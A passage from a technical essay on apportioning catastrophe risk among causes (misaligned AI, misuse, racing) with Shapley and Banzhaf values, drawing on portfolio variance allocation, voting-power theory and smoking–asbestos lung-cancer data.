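Percentages cannot simply be averaged, because they omit the size of each expert's total. Averaging them counts both experts equally, while averaging the points gives expert A five times as much weight because A's total is five times as large. The 79% is the right figure for someone who thinks the two experts are equally likely to be correct, since that person's own probability of a catastrophe is the average of the experts' probabilities. If expert B had put the total risk at a thousandth of a point and kept the same proportions, the average percentage would still be 57.5%, although nearly all the expected risk would come from expert A's table.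 A panel that publishes only percentages therefore leaves out the totals readers need to combine them.

The result holds only if the analyst pools the experts by ordinary averaging. An alternative, the geometric mean (the square root of the product of two figures), reduces the influence of very high estimates. Suppose the baseline is zero and neither expert sees any interaction, so that each cause's share equals its risk alone. The geometric means are 2.12 points for the first cause, 1.22 for the second and 4.47 for both together. This pooling creates a joint term of 1.13 points that neither expert believes in, and the first cause now gets 60%.

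Additivity makes it simpler to calculate how much each asset contributes to a portfolio's score. *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari, 2016) uses a standard score, the portfolio's expected return minus a multiple of its variance, which is the average squared distance of the return from its mean. By additivity, the expected return and the variance can be divided among the assets separately. An asset's share of the expected return is its own expected return, and its share of the variance is its covariance with the whole portfolio, a measure of how far the two move together. Investors can calculate both shares without listing the combinations of assets.

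Leave-one-out effects and the risks from each cause alone average across experts in the same way, so none of this favours the Shapley value over these simpler measures.

### What additivity assumes about the table

One of Jung and colleagues' conditions implies additivity, though they do not list it among their axioms. The condition requires the shares to minimize a weighted sum, over all groups of causes, of the squared difference between the group's total share and the outcome when only those causes are set. Their proof uses this to show that each share is a weighted sum of the entries in the table, which makes the rule additive.

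For three causes, the Shapley shares are the three numbers adding up to 15 that come closest to the other six entries, counting all squared errors equally. In the running example, the fit is poor. The shares give 4.33 points for racing alone, where the table has 0, and 10.67 for misaligned AI with misuse, where the table has 6. They are too high for all six entries, because a sum of shares cannot reproduce a risk that appears mainly when causes combine.

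Additivity also assumes that the tables can be summed. One team's table for engineered pandemics and another's for all other catastrophes can be added only if the teams count each possible catastrophe in just one table. For example, if two independent hazards have a 90% and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe and the baseline is zero, their separate risks sum to 140 points, but the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.1 × 0.5, or 95%. The table for both hazards is therefore not the sum of the two separate tables, so the axiom does not require the hazards to keep their 90 and 50 points. The Shapley value divides the 45-point overlap equally, giving them 67.5 and 27.5 points, or 71% and 29% of the total.

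The hazards do add up on the log survival scale, −ln(1 − p), which also removed crowding, because the logarithm turns the product of the two chances of escape into a sum. The 90% hazard measures 2.30 and the 50% hazard 0.69, for a total of 3.00. The two do not interact on this scale, and the split is 77% to 23%.

Both splits satisfy all four axioms, each for its own table. The uniqueness theorem fixes the rule for dividing a table but not the scale on which the table is written. Young's derivation does not assume additivity, but it leads to the same value and so also leaves the choice of scale open.

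In the running example, the choice of scale hardly matters. With a baseline of zero, misaligned AI, racing and misuse get shares of 48.9%, 28.9% and 22.2% on the probability scale, and 48.4%, 29.4% and 22.2% on the log survival scale. Even hazards of 50% and 10% get shares of 86.4% and 13.6% on the probability scale, and 86.8% and 13.2% on the log survival scale. The results differ noticeably only when at least two of the hazards are large.

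### Variance and standard deviation

Finance has the same problem in a milder setting. The variance of a portfolio and its standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, describe the same fluctuations, but they lead to different Shapley shares. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues work through three independent assets with variances of 1, 4 and 9:

| Variance of the asset | Share of the portfolio's variance | Share of its standard deviation |
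|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 28.6% | 31.2% |
| 9 | 64.3% | 56.9% |

Variances of independent assets add, as log survival probabilities do for independent hazards. Taking the square root to get standard deviation compresses large totals, as probability does near 100%, and in both cases the compressed scale gives more even shares. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues proved that standard deviation gives the more even split for two assets and conjectured that it always does. Galeotti and Rabitti's *On the comparison of Shapley values for variance and standard deviation games* (2021) proves the conjecture for any number of independent assets but gives counterexamples with three dependent ones. Their *Tail Variance Allocation, Shapley Value, and the Majorization Problem* (2024) measures fluctuations only in the extreme part of the distribution and gives examples where the two scales rank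 the assets' contributions in opposite orders.

The scale can even determine whether a contributor looks idle. Suppose one asset has a variance of 1 and a second always moves twice as far in the opposite direction, so its variance is 4 and the portfolio's is 1. The first asset's share of the variance is −1, which is negative because it offsets part of the second. Its share of the standard deviation is exactly 0, the average of the 1 it adds alone and the 1 it removes when it joins the second asset. But the first asset is not null on either scale, and someone who sold it because they read the zero as "makes no difference" would double the portfolio's standard deviation.

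Hagan, Lesniewski and colleagues (2021), in *Portfolio risk allocation through Shapley value*, proposed a shortcut for standard deviation that rescales the variance shares. If the shortcut were exact, each risk factor would have the same percentage share of the standard deviation as of the variance. They called it "remarkably accurate", but in their test with 25 simulated risk factors, the largest share of the standard deviation was 24.0 by the shortcut and 18.7 by direct simulation.

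Merging contributors also changes their combined share on one scale but not on the other. If an analyst treats the assets with variances 4 and 9 as one, their combined share of the variance remains 13, but their combined share of the standard deviation drops from 3.30 to 3.17. Similarly, three independent 50% hazards get 29.2 points each, and merging two of them into a single 75% hazard lowers their combined share from 58.3 to 56.25 points. On the log-survival scale, merging independent hazards does not change their combined share, which removes part of the earlier difficulty about who decides what counts as one cause.

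*Explaining Risks* (Chen, 2025) extends the Shapley value to any measure of financial risk and any model with several inputs. The value assigned to a set S of inputs is the risk of the model's output when the inputs in S fluctuate and the others stay at a fixed baseline. In one test, using an option to buy the S&P 500 index at the end of 2008, the standard deviation of the option's price the next day was 19.6. The method attributed 13.8 of this to the index itself, 5.7 to its volatility and 0.1 to interest rates.

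Chen also shows that such measures cannot satisfy efficiency, the null player axiom and additivity over portfolios together. For example, two independent assets with standard deviations of 3 and 4 each account for their own risk when held separately. If their shares had to stay the same when an investor combined them, the shares would sum to 7, but the portfolio's standard deviation is 5. That leaves additivity over tables, which Chen suggests may not be strictly necessary either.

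As an alternative, Chen considers Euler's decomposition, which divides the 5 in proportion to each asset's covariance with the portfolio. This gives 1.8 and 3.2, while the Shapley value gives 2 and 3. Euler's rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom but is not additive over tables. Chen prefers the Shapley value mainly because it is easier to explain for complicated models, to which Euler's rule does not apply directly.

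### The scale for a catastrophe that can happen only once

In finance, the right scale depends on what an investor wants to know. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, there are only three options: probability, expected loss and log survival.

Expected loss is the probability of each outcome multiplied by the harm it does, summed over the outcomes. If the harm is always the same, as with human extinction, expected loss is just probability times a constant, and the percentages are identical. If the harm varies, the ranking can reverse. Suppose the Shapley shares are as follows for two outcomes that exclude each other:

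| Cause | Catastrophe with 1 million deaths | Extinction, 8 billion deaths | Total probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 4 points | 0.1 points | 4.1 points | 8.0 million |
| Misaligned AI | 1 point | 0.4 points | 1.4 points | 32.0 million |

Misuse accounts for 75% of the probability of a catastrophe, but misaligned AI accounts for 80% of the expected deaths. Additivity lets analysts divide the probability of each outcome among the causes separately, multiply each share by the deaths and add the results. They still have to estimate the deaths, and the result depends mostly on tenths of a percentage point in the extinction column. A chart that uses the Delphi study's single threshold of one million deaths avoids that sensitivity by treating extinction and a much smaller disaster as equally bad.

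The best argument for log survival is that its shares don't depend on the time horizon. If hazards of 90% and 50% per period persist for ten periods instead of one, both are almost certain to strike, and their shares on the probability scale approach equality, at 50.05% and 49.95%. On the scale of log survival, the split is 77% to 23% over any number of periods.

Probability is the better scale when experts disagree. If one expert puts the risk at 90% and another at 10%, a person with equal confidence in both should expect a catastrophe with probability 50%. Averaging their figures on the scale of log survival gives 1.20, which corresponds to 70%. But shares that stay the same when independent hazards combine require log survival, while shares that average across experts require probability or a multiple of it, so no scale provides both of these benefits of additivity.

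For a one-off catastrophe, averaging across experts is the more important of the two because experts disagree widely, governments weigh their options by probability, and log survival is awkward to interpret for an event that cannot recur, such as extinction. A value of 2.30 is the number of strikes to expect over the period if strikes could repeat.

If both hazards act at constant rates, the 77% from log survival is the chance that the 90% hazard strikes first, given that either strikes. Multiplying by the total risk of 95% gives 73 points for the 90% hazard and 22 for the other, compared with 67.5 and 27.5 from the Shapley value. These are the probabilities that each hazard is the one that causes the catastrophe, which is probably how many readers interpret a risk chart. Like Euler's rule, this division is efficient but not additive over tables of probabilities. It also requires hazards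 that can strike separately. Racing and misaligned AI produce their 6 joint points only together, so neither can strike first, and those points cannot be divided this way.

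## The Banzhaf value and other weightings of the same contributions

A division of risk depends on the scale of the table, but also on how the rule weights each cause's marginal contributions. In the running example, racing's four marginal contributions are 0, 6, 2 and 9 points. The Shapley value gives the first and the last of them twice the weight of the middle two. The Banzhaf value weights all four equally, which gives racing 17/4 = 4.25 points. For n causes the formula is

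βᵢ(v) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over all 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets S of the other causes.

| Cause | Adds to neither of the others | Adds to one of the others | Adds to both | Banzhaf value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, misaligned AI | 4 | 4 (U), 10 (R) | 11 | 7.25 | 7.33 |
| U, misuse | 2 | 2 (M), 4 (R) | 5 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| R, racing | 0 | 6 (M), 2 (U) | 9 | 4.25 | 4.33 |
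| Sum | | | | 14.75 | 15 |

Every Banzhaf value in the table is 1/12 of a point below the corresponding Shapley value, because the two rules differ only on the three-way joint term. In any table with three causes, the gap is a twelfth of that term. Since the gap is the same for every cause, switching between the two rules cannot change how the causes rank.

The Banzhaf value comes from the study of voting. Felsenthal and Machover, in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace it to the geneticist Lionel Penrose, who proposed it in 1946. Few political scientists noticed, and the lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965 while criticizing weighted voting in American legislatures. In both versions, a member's power is her chance of changing the outcome. Suppose she sits on a committee of five that decides by simple majority, and the other four members vote by tossing coins. Her vote is decisive when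 those four split evenly, which happens in 6 of their 16 possible voting patterns, so her Banzhaf value is 37.5%. If the committee requires unanimity, her vote is decisive in only 1 of the 16 patterns, so her value is 6.25%. The Shapley value gives her 20% under both rules.

Felsenthal and Machover count this against the Shapley value as a measure of power. They distinguish influence over a decision from an expected share of a fixed prize, and they argue that most decisions produce a public good or a public harm, which nobody divides among the winners. A catastrophe is also a public harm, so it is at least as natural to ask how often each cause would make a difference as to ask what its share is.

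### One probability for all the other causes

Weighting every set equally amounts to tossing a fair coin for each of the other causes to decide whether it is present. More generally, one can draw a number t between 0 and 1 from some probability distribution, then let each of the other causes be present with probability t, independently of the rest. A cause's share is its expected marginal contribution over both steps. Dubey and colleagues proved that every semivalue arises in this way from exactly one distribution of t.

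In the running example, misaligned AI creates 4 points alone, shares 6 points with one other cause and shares 1 point with both. A pair's joint term counts only if the other member is present, which has probability t, and the three-way term needs both of the others, which has probability t². For a fixed t, the three shares are therefore

- M: 4 + 6t + t²
- U: 2 + 2t + t²
- R: 8t + t²

| Value of t | M | U | R | Sum |
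|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk alone) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 1/3 | 6.11 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 11.67 |
| 1/2 (Banzhaf value) | 7.25 | 3.25 | 4.25 | 14.75 |
| 1 (leave-one-out effect) | 11 | 5 | 9 | 25 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 (Shapley value) | 7.33 | 3.33 | 4.33 | 15 |

Misuse outranks racing when t is below one third, and the order reverses when t is above it. Misaligned AI ranks first at every t. The four measures in the running example so far therefore differ only in what they assume about which other causes are present alongside each cause.

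The last column also shows why the Shapley value is the only efficient semivalue. If each cause is present with probability t, the expected risk is 6t + 8t² + t³, which rises from 0 to 15 as t goes from 0 to 1. The shares at a given t sum to the slope of this curve, 6 + 16t + 3t². The Shapley value averages the shares evenly over t from 0 to 1, so they sum to the full rise of 15. The shares at a single t can also sum to 15, as they do here at t ≈ 0.513, but the same t would give the wrong total in other tables.

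The theorem assumes that one rule works for lists of any length and that adding a null cause leaves the other shares unchanged. Without this assumption, an analyst with three causes could count only the cases in which exactly one of the other two is present, which would give racing (6 + 2)/2 = 4 points. No value of t produces this rule, because two causes that are each independently present with probability t always have some chance of both being present or both being absent. The rule also fails when the analyst adds a null cause, such as the colour of the developers' logos. Symmetry gives sets of the same size the same weight, so any weight on single causes would also count the logos alone, and any weight on pairs would also count misaligned AI with misuse. Neither of these sets contains exactly one of the two original causes.

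### Which probability suits a real risk

Penrose defended treating votes as coin tosses because nobody can easily predict how an elected representative will vote. Banzhaf first claimed to assume nothing about which voting combinations were likely, and later argued that all of them are equally likely before anyone knows the issues. That assumption suits someone designing a constitution, who wants to judge the rules without knowing what the members will want, but an analyst dividing the risk of a catastrophe is partly trying to find out how likely the causes are.

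Even for voting, the assumption fits the data poorly. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested it on American and European elections. If voters tossed coins, each voter's chance of deciding the result would be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters, or about 1 in 1,250 with a million voters. In the election data, the chance was roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters itself, because large elections are much less close than coin tossing predicts.

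Gelman and colleagues mention a simple alternative, though they consider it too limited for real elections. It lets the common probability of voting for a party vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The chance of deciding the election then falls to about 1 in 125,000, compared with 1 in a million under the even spread of the Shapley value. A distribution of t therefore fits elections better than a fixed one half, but the right distribution is far narrower than Shapley's.

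Causes of a catastrophe may also become more likely together, for example when weak regulation encourages both racing and misuse. In the running example, this uncertainty about t hardly matters as long as t averages one half, because the spread of t affects only the three-way term and can't raise any share more than a quarter of a point above its Banzhaf value. The average matters much more. A government that expects each of the other causes to be present with probability 0.9 should credit racing with 8.01 points instead of 4.25.

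Few analysts would give every cause the same probability. Engineers' standard measure of how much a component matters to a machine is Birnbaum importance, the probability that the state of the whole system depends on that component, given how reliable the others are. Marichal and Mathonet (2012), in *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions*, point out that this measure reduces to the Banzhaf value when every component works with probability one half, and they give the version for arbitrary reliabilities. The equivalent in game theory is the family of multinomial values, which, according to *A Note on Multinomial Probabilistic Values*, give each player its own probability and first appeared in work on reliability.

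Suppose, purely for illustration, that misaligned AI is present with probability 0.5, misuse with 0.9 and racing with 0.8. The expected risk is then 8 points above baseline, and the importance of each cause is:

| Cause | Probability of being present | Birnbaum importance | Fall in expected risk if someone rules the cause out |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, misaligned AI | 0.5 | 9.52 | 4.76 |
| U, misuse | 0.9 | 4.00 | 3.60 |
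| R, racing | 0.8 | 5.25 | 4.20 |

Racing's importance of 5.25 is the sum of 6 × 0.5 from its joint term with misaligned AI, 2 × 0.9 from its joint term with misuse, and 0.5 × 0.9 from the three-way term. Racing's own probability does not enter the calculation. The importance is the change in expected risk per unit change in that probability, so a treaty that cut it from 0.8 to 0.7 would lower the expected risk by 0.525 points. Multiplying the importance by the probability gives the fall in expected risk from ending the race altogether, 4.2 points. A government would want to know both figures, but not a share based on coin tosses.

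Using real probabilities means giving up symmetry. Suppose a catastrophe of 12 points needs any two of three causes, so that the risk function treats all three alike. If their probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, their importances are 4.56, 4.08 and 3.12 points, so the least likely cause ranks first. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the order reverses and the most likely cause gets 4.56. *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (2016) notes that the ranking in such a system reverses at one half. A cause makes a difference here only if exactly one of the other two is present. When all three are rare, this happens most often for the least likely cause, because the other two are more likely to occur. When all three are common, the other two are often both present, but least often for the most likely cause.

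These calculations assume that the causes are independent. Marichal and Mathonet proved that the difference between the average risk with a cause and the average risk without it is guaranteed, whatever the table, to equal a weighted average of that cause's marginal contributions only if the causes are independent. Suppose that misuse is absent and that racing and misaligned AI always appear together or not at all. The risk is 10 points with racing and 0 without it, a difference of 10, although racing adds at most 6 points to the risk from misaligned AI. The other 4 points come from misaligned AI alone, so the comparison credits racing with the effect of something that accompanies it, as with the red logos.

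### Conjunctive and redundant causes under coin tossing

The Shapley value gives each cause 4 points whether a 12-point catastrophe needs all three causes, any two or any one. The Banzhaf value does somewhat better:

| The catastrophe needs | Share of each cause at a fixed t | At t = 1/2 (Banzhaf value) | Sum of the three Banzhaf values | At t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three causes | 12t² | 3 | 9 | 7.68 |
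| Any two causes | 24t(1 − t) | 6 | 18 | 3.84 |
| Any one cause | 12(1 − t)² | 3 | 9 | 0.48 |

If any two of the three causes suffice, a cause makes the difference in two of the four combinations of the others. If all three are necessary, or any one suffices, it does so in only one. The Banzhaf value therefore distinguishes the first structure from the other two. But it cannot distinguish conjunctive causes from redundant ones, and that distinction matters more for policy. When all three causes are necessary, a cause makes the difference only if both of the others are present. When any one suffices, it makes the difference only if both are absent. These two cases are equally likely if a coin toss decides whether each of the other causes is present. The same problem arises for any distribution of t, the probability that each other cause is present, that is symmetric around one half, including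 the uniform distribution that gives the Shapley value.

Publishing Banzhaf values for groups as well as single causes does not distinguish the conjunctive structure, where the catastrophe needs all three causes, from the redundant one, where any one suffices. Marichal and Mathonet define a group's value as the average rise in risk when the whole group joins a randomly chosen set of the remaining causes. Both structures give 3 points for each cause, 6 for each pair and 12 for all three. In general, the Banzhaf values of all groups contain only half of the information in the table. If each remaining cause is instead included with a fixed probability t, strictly between 0 and 1 and not equal to one half, the group values determine every entry. At t = 0.8, each pair gets 9.6 points in the conjunctive structure and 2.4 in the redundant one.

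The sums in the table raise a different problem, which grows with the number of causes. If a catastrophe needs all of ten causes, each cause makes a difference in only one of the 512 combinations of the other nine. The ten Banzhaf values add up to 10/512, or about 2% of the risk, although removing any one cause would eliminate all of it. If any five of the ten suffice, each makes a difference in 126 of the 512 combinations, and the values add up to 246%. A reader who saw either set on a chart would badly misjudge the total risk.

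Dubey and colleagues worked out which semivalues avoid such extremes. If no cause ever lowers the risk and the probability density of t never exceeds c, the shares sum to at most c times the total risk. For the Shapley value c is 1, and for a government that spreads t evenly between 0.8 and 1 it is 5. The Banzhaf value fixes t at one point, so no such limit holds, and its shares can sum to an arbitrarily large number as the list of causes gets longer.

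When causes can lower the risk as well as raise it, their positive and negative contributions can cancel. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guide to these measures for people who explain AI systems, describes a table whose entry is 1 for any one or two of three players and 0 for all three. The table could represent three groups that deter each other only when all of them are armed. Each player adds 1 to an empty set, nothing to a single player and −1 to a pair, so its Banzhaf and Shapley values are both zero even though it is not a null player. Naudot and colleagues show that if no player ever lowers the total, at least one Banzhaf value is above zero unless the whole table is zero.

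### A reversal with four causes

With three causes, the Shapley and Banzhaf values always rank the causes in the same order. With more causes, the two rankings can be opposite, as Saari and Sieberg showed in *Some Surprising Properties of Power Indices*. They also found that different measures can produce over a trillion strict rankings of the players in a single 15-player game.

Four causes are enough to reverse a pair. Suppose that cause A is dangerous together with C or D, while B matters only when C and D are both present:

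| Causes present | Risk above baseline, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A and C; A and D | 2 |
| A, B and C; A, B and D; A, C and D | 2 |
| B, C and D | 5 |
| A, B, C and D | 6 |
| Any other combination | 0 |

Cause A adds 2 points when it joins C alone, D alone or any two of the other causes, and 1 point when it joins all three. Cause B adds 5 points when it joins C and D, 4 points when it joins all three other causes, and nothing otherwise. The Banzhaf value averages each cause's eight marginal contributions equally, so A gets 11/8 = 1.375 points and B gets 9/8 = 1.125.

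The Shapley value puts a weight of 1/4 on the empty set, 1/4 on the full set of the other three causes and 1/12 on each of the six sets in between. A then gets 10/12 + 1/4 = 1.08, while B gets 5/12 + 4/4 = 1.42. The order reverses because the full set, where B adds 4 points and A adds only 1, has twice as much weight in the Shapley value as in the Banzhaf value.

The shares are 4t − 2t² − t³ for A and 5t² − t³ for B. A's share is larger when t is below 4/7 and B's is larger when t is above it, so neither rule settles which cause is more important. An analyst should rank A first if they think the other causes will probably be absent, but rank B first by a wide margin if they already see all of them, since removing B would then lower the risk by 4 points and removing A would lower it by only 1.

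### Merged causes

The Banzhaf value has a property called 2-efficiency, which the Shapley value lacks. If an analyst merges two causes into one that is either wholly present or wholly absent, the merged cause gets exactly the sum of the two original shares. This bears on the problem of who decides what counts as a single cause. *Axiomatic characterizations of generalized values*, by Marichal, Kojadinovic and Fujimoto, shows that the Banzhaf value is the only semivalue with this property, just as the Shapley value is the only efficient one, so no semivalue is both efficient and 2-efficient.

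If misaligned AI and racing are merged in the running example, the table has 10 points for the merged cause alone, 2 for misuse alone and 15 for both. The merged cause has a Banzhaf value of (10 + 13)/2 = 11.5, which equals the sum of the separate Banzhaf values, 7.25 + 4.25. Its Shapley value is also 11.5, since the two rules coincide for two causes, but the separate Shapley values added up to 11.67. Under the Shapley value, merging therefore moves a sixth of a point from the pair to misuse.

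The property protects only the causes that the analyst merges. Take the catastrophe of 12 points that needs all three causes, and merge two of them:

| Rule | Two causes listed separately | The same two merged | Third cause before | Third cause after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 4 + 4 = 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Banzhaf value | 3 + 3 = 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

Under the Banzhaf value, merging two of the causes leaves their combined value at 6 points, but the third cause's value doubles from 3 to 6 although nothing about it has changed. The third cause's proportion of the sum rises from a third to a half, as it does under the Shapley value. The combined value is also sure to stay the same only when two causes merge. Merging all three gives a single cause with 12 points, although their separate values added up to 9.

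Splitting a cause has the opposite effect. When an analyst split racing into a race between companies and a race between states that do harm only together, racing's combined Shapley share rose from 4.33 to 5.83. Its combined Banzhaf value stayed at 4.25, but misaligned AI dropped from 7.25 to 5.63 points and misuse from 3.25 to 2.63, because their joint terms with racing now counted only when both races were present. Racing's proportion of the Banzhaf sum rose from 29% to 34%. A reader would conclude from the points that the other two causes had become less dangerous, and from the percentages that racing had become more dangerous. Naudot and colleagues accordingly advise against comparing scores across different groupings of the same players.

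### Rescaling the Banzhaf values

The rescaling that Weber criticized multiplies all the Banzhaf values by the same number so that they add up to the total. In the running example, this changes 7.25, 3.25 and 4.25 into 7.37, 3.31 and 4.32, which are all within 0.04 points of the Shapley shares. Although the correction is small, it removes most of the reasons for preferring the Banzhaf value.

Rescaled Banzhaf values satisfy efficiency and symmetry, so they give each cause 4 points in all three of the 12-point structures. This removes the difference between the any-two case and the other two, which the unscaled values showed. Rescaling also removes the protection against merging, since a pair of causes in the all-needed structure gets 8 points when listed separately and 6 when merged, as under the Shapley value.

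Rescaling the Banzhaf values also breaks additivity. Suppose one table contains 4 points that cause A creates alone, and another contains 12 points that need A, B and C together. A's rescaled share is 4 points in each table, or 8 in total. In the combined table, the Banzhaf values are 7, 3 and 3, and scaling them up from 13 to 16 gives A 8.62 points. Two experts with these tables would therefore get a different result if they rescaled their shares before averaging than if they averaged the tables first.

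The largest loss from rescaling is the absolute size of each value. Felsenthal and Machover criticize users, including themselves in earlier work, who concluded from a lower rescaled value that a voter had lost power. Their counterexample carries over to risk. Suppose a 12-point catastrophe needs A, B and C, and a fourth cause, D, makes no difference. Then D changes, so that any three of the four causes suffice. A's Banzhaf value rises from 3 to 4.5 points, because A now matters in three of the eight combinations of the others instead of two. Its rescaled value falls from 4 to 3 points, because four causes now share the total instead of three.

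Even the rise to 4.5 points depends on the coin toss being fair. If each other cause is present with probability t, A's share changes from 12t² to 36t²(1 − t), which is an increase only if t is below two thirds. For a government that already observes all four causes, the leave-one-out effect of A falls from 12 points to zero, because B, C and D are now enough to cause the catastrophe without A.

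## Attributions computed from real data and simulations

Invented tables can show how a rule behaves, but not whether its odd behaviour matters in practice. Several research teams have computed shares from disease rates, market prices and computer simulations. They could not choose the numbers in their tables freely, although each team still had to decide what an entry meant.

### Lung cancer after smoking and asbestos

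In 1986, researchers in the Norwegian county of Telemark reported how the risk of lung cancer varied with smoking and exposure to asbestos. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, used their figures to divide responsibility for the disease in a worker with both exposures:

| Exposure | Risk of lung cancer | Risk above baseline, in percentage points |
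|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12% | 0 |
| Smoking only | 0.95% | 0.83 |
| Asbestos only | 0.67% | 0.55 |
| Both | 4.51% | 4.39 |

The joint term is 4.39 − 0.83 − 0.55 = 3.01 points, more than two thirds of the risk above baseline. Without smoking, the worker's risk would have been 3.84 points lower, and without asbestos 3.56 points lower. These leave-one-out effects are 85% and 79% of the full 4.51% risk, so they sum to 164% of it.

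To avoid counting cases twice, Luo and colleagues classify workers by what would happen to them under each combination of exposures. Their symmetric rule splits responsibility equally when both exposures play a part:

| Type of worker | Develops cancer | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergistic | Only with both exposures | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Parallel | With either exposure | 50% | 50% | 0% |
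| Smoking-only | Whenever the worker smokes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Asbestos-only | Whenever asbestos is present | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Doomed | Always | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Nobody can find out which type a sick worker belongs to, so the rule averages the rows, weighting each type by its probability among workers who had both exposures and fell ill. Luo and colleagues assume that neither exposure prevents the disease, that neither affects the other, and that people with different exposures are otherwise comparable. The average assigns 51.77% of the responsibility to smoking, 45.57% to asbestos and 2.66% to background factors such as genetic susceptibility.

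These are Shapley shares. With two causes, smoking comes first in one order and second in the other, so its Shapley value is

½ (p_smoking − p_neither) + ½ (p_both − p_asbestos),

where each p is the risk under that exposure. Dividing by p_both turns this into a fraction of the disease:

(p_both + p_smoking − p_asbestos − p_neither) / (2 × p_both) = (4.51 + 0.95 − 0.67 − 0.12) / 9.02 = 51.77%.

Luo and colleagues derive the same formula from their types. The background share, 0.12/4.51, is the baseline risk, which a risk function leaves out.

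The two calculations agree because of additivity. Each type is a risk function whose entries are all 0 or 1, and the symmetric rule gives each type its Shapley shares. As with the tables of several experts, averaging the shares gives the same result as averaging the tables and then computing the shares, and the averaged table is the one the researchers measured. With only two causes, the Banzhaf value equals the Shapley value, so these data cannot be used to choose between the two rules.

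### Why the mix of types cancels out

Additivity also solves a problem that would otherwise block the calculation, since the four rates do not reveal how common each type is. Let q be the percentage of people who are of the parallel type. Then 0.83 − q are smoking-only, 0.55 − q are asbestos-only and 3.01 + q are synergistic. Smoking's share in points is

(0.83 − q) + ½ (3.01 + q) + ½ q = 2.335,

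whatever q is.

Two imaginary populations show the same thing more simply. In one, half the people are synergistic and half are parallel, and in the other, half are smoking-only and half are asbestos-only. In both, cancer develops in half of those who only smoke, half of those exposed only to asbestos, and everyone with both exposures, so no study of disease rates could tell the populations apart. An additive rule must give both populations the same shares, so an analyst using such a rule doesn't need to know which population is real. Luo and colleagues call this requirement structural balance and prove that, when a rule meets it, the rates determine the shares exactly.

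This is a practical argument for additivity, and it would also apply to a catastrophe whose mechanism is unknown. But shares that do not depend on the mechanism cannot reveal it. Among workers with both exposures, between 66.7% and 78.9% of the cancers are synergistic, which cannot be inferred from the nearly even split between smoking and asbestos. If the rates had been 2.455% for smoking alone, 2.175% for asbestos alone and 4.51% for both, the joint term would be zero and the shares would be the same. Removing smoking would then lower the risk of a worker with both exposures by 52%, compared with 85% in the real data.

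### Four rules for the same worker

Luo and colleagues also tried three rules that express other views of responsibility. The balanced rule assigns more responsibility to the patient's own vulnerability, including 40% in synergistic cases. The workplace-oriented rule is for cases where people judge negligent exposure to asbestos more blameworthy than smoking. It assigns asbestos 60% in synergistic cases, 70% in parallel ones and 20% even in smoking-only cases, where asbestos made no difference. The smoking-oriented rule shifts responsibility towards smoking instead.

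| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric (Shapley) | 51.77% | 45.57% | 2.66% |
| Balanced | 32.55% | 30.07% | 37.38% |
| Smoking-oriented | 61.15–62.37% | 35.23–36.45% | 2.39% |
| Workplace-oriented | 40.20–41.42% | 56.19–57.41% | 2.39% |

The symmetric rule assigns more responsibility to smoking than to asbestos, and the workplace-oriented rule does the reverse. The workplace-oriented rule violates symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity. Because it is not additive, the unknown mix of types no longer cancels out, and the rates determine only a range of attributions. The balanced rule keeps structural balance, so it still gives exact figures. However, it violates efficiency, because it assigns the two exposures 63% of the responsibility although they account for 97% of the risk.

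The ranges are only about 1.2 points wide, whereas the choice of rule moves asbestos's share from 30% to 57%. Better data on mechanisms would therefore do little to settle that share. All four rules fit the Telemark rates equally well because they differ only in how they assign responsibility. Anyone who rejects the workplace-oriented rule has to argue that an employer's negligence matters when judging the employer but should not change asbestos's share of the risk.

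When one cause dominates, the data can still determine the ranking. Luo and colleagues repeated the exercise with an invented rate of 4.00% for asbestos alone, leaving the other three rates unchanged. Asbestos then ranked first under all four rules, with 82.48% under the symmetric rule and 64% to 65% under the smoking-oriented rule.

Courts may not want to divide responsibility into shares. In *Sienkiewicz v. Greif*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2011, a claimant had developed mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, after exposure both at work and in the general environment. The exposure at work had raised the risk by only about 18%, so removing it would have lowered the total risk by about 15%. Luo and colleagues recount that the court nonetheless assigned full responsibility to the exposure at work because it had materially increased the risk.

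### Government debt in the Eurozone

With more than two causes, the Shapley and Banzhaf values can disagree. *Allocation of risk capital in a cost cooperative game* (Bernardi, Cerqueti and Palestini, 2018) compares them using the prices of credit default swaps during the Eurozone debt crisis. These contracts insure lenders against a borrower's default and become more expensive as default looks more likely. The data cover eight governments from July 2008 to December 2014, except that Greece's prices end in March 2012.

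Bernardi and colleagues treated Germany as the one safe country and Belgium, France, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain as possible sources of contagion. For each set of these seven countries, they calculated how much worse Germany's average result in its worst 5% of cases becomes when those countries are in distress together. This gives a table of 2⁷ = 128 entries, which they recalculated over time from the most recent 26 weeks of price changes.

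Few of the 128 combinations can have occurred in 26 weeks, so the team fitted a joint normal distribution to the eight price series and calculated each entry in the table from it. Because the distribution has 44 parameters, more than the number of weeks, they used a method that sets weak links between countries to zero. They acknowledged that evidence does not always support the normal distribution. Assuming it is a serious weakness in a table about extreme events, because kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur, ranges from 10 to 33 in their own summary of the daily price changes, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

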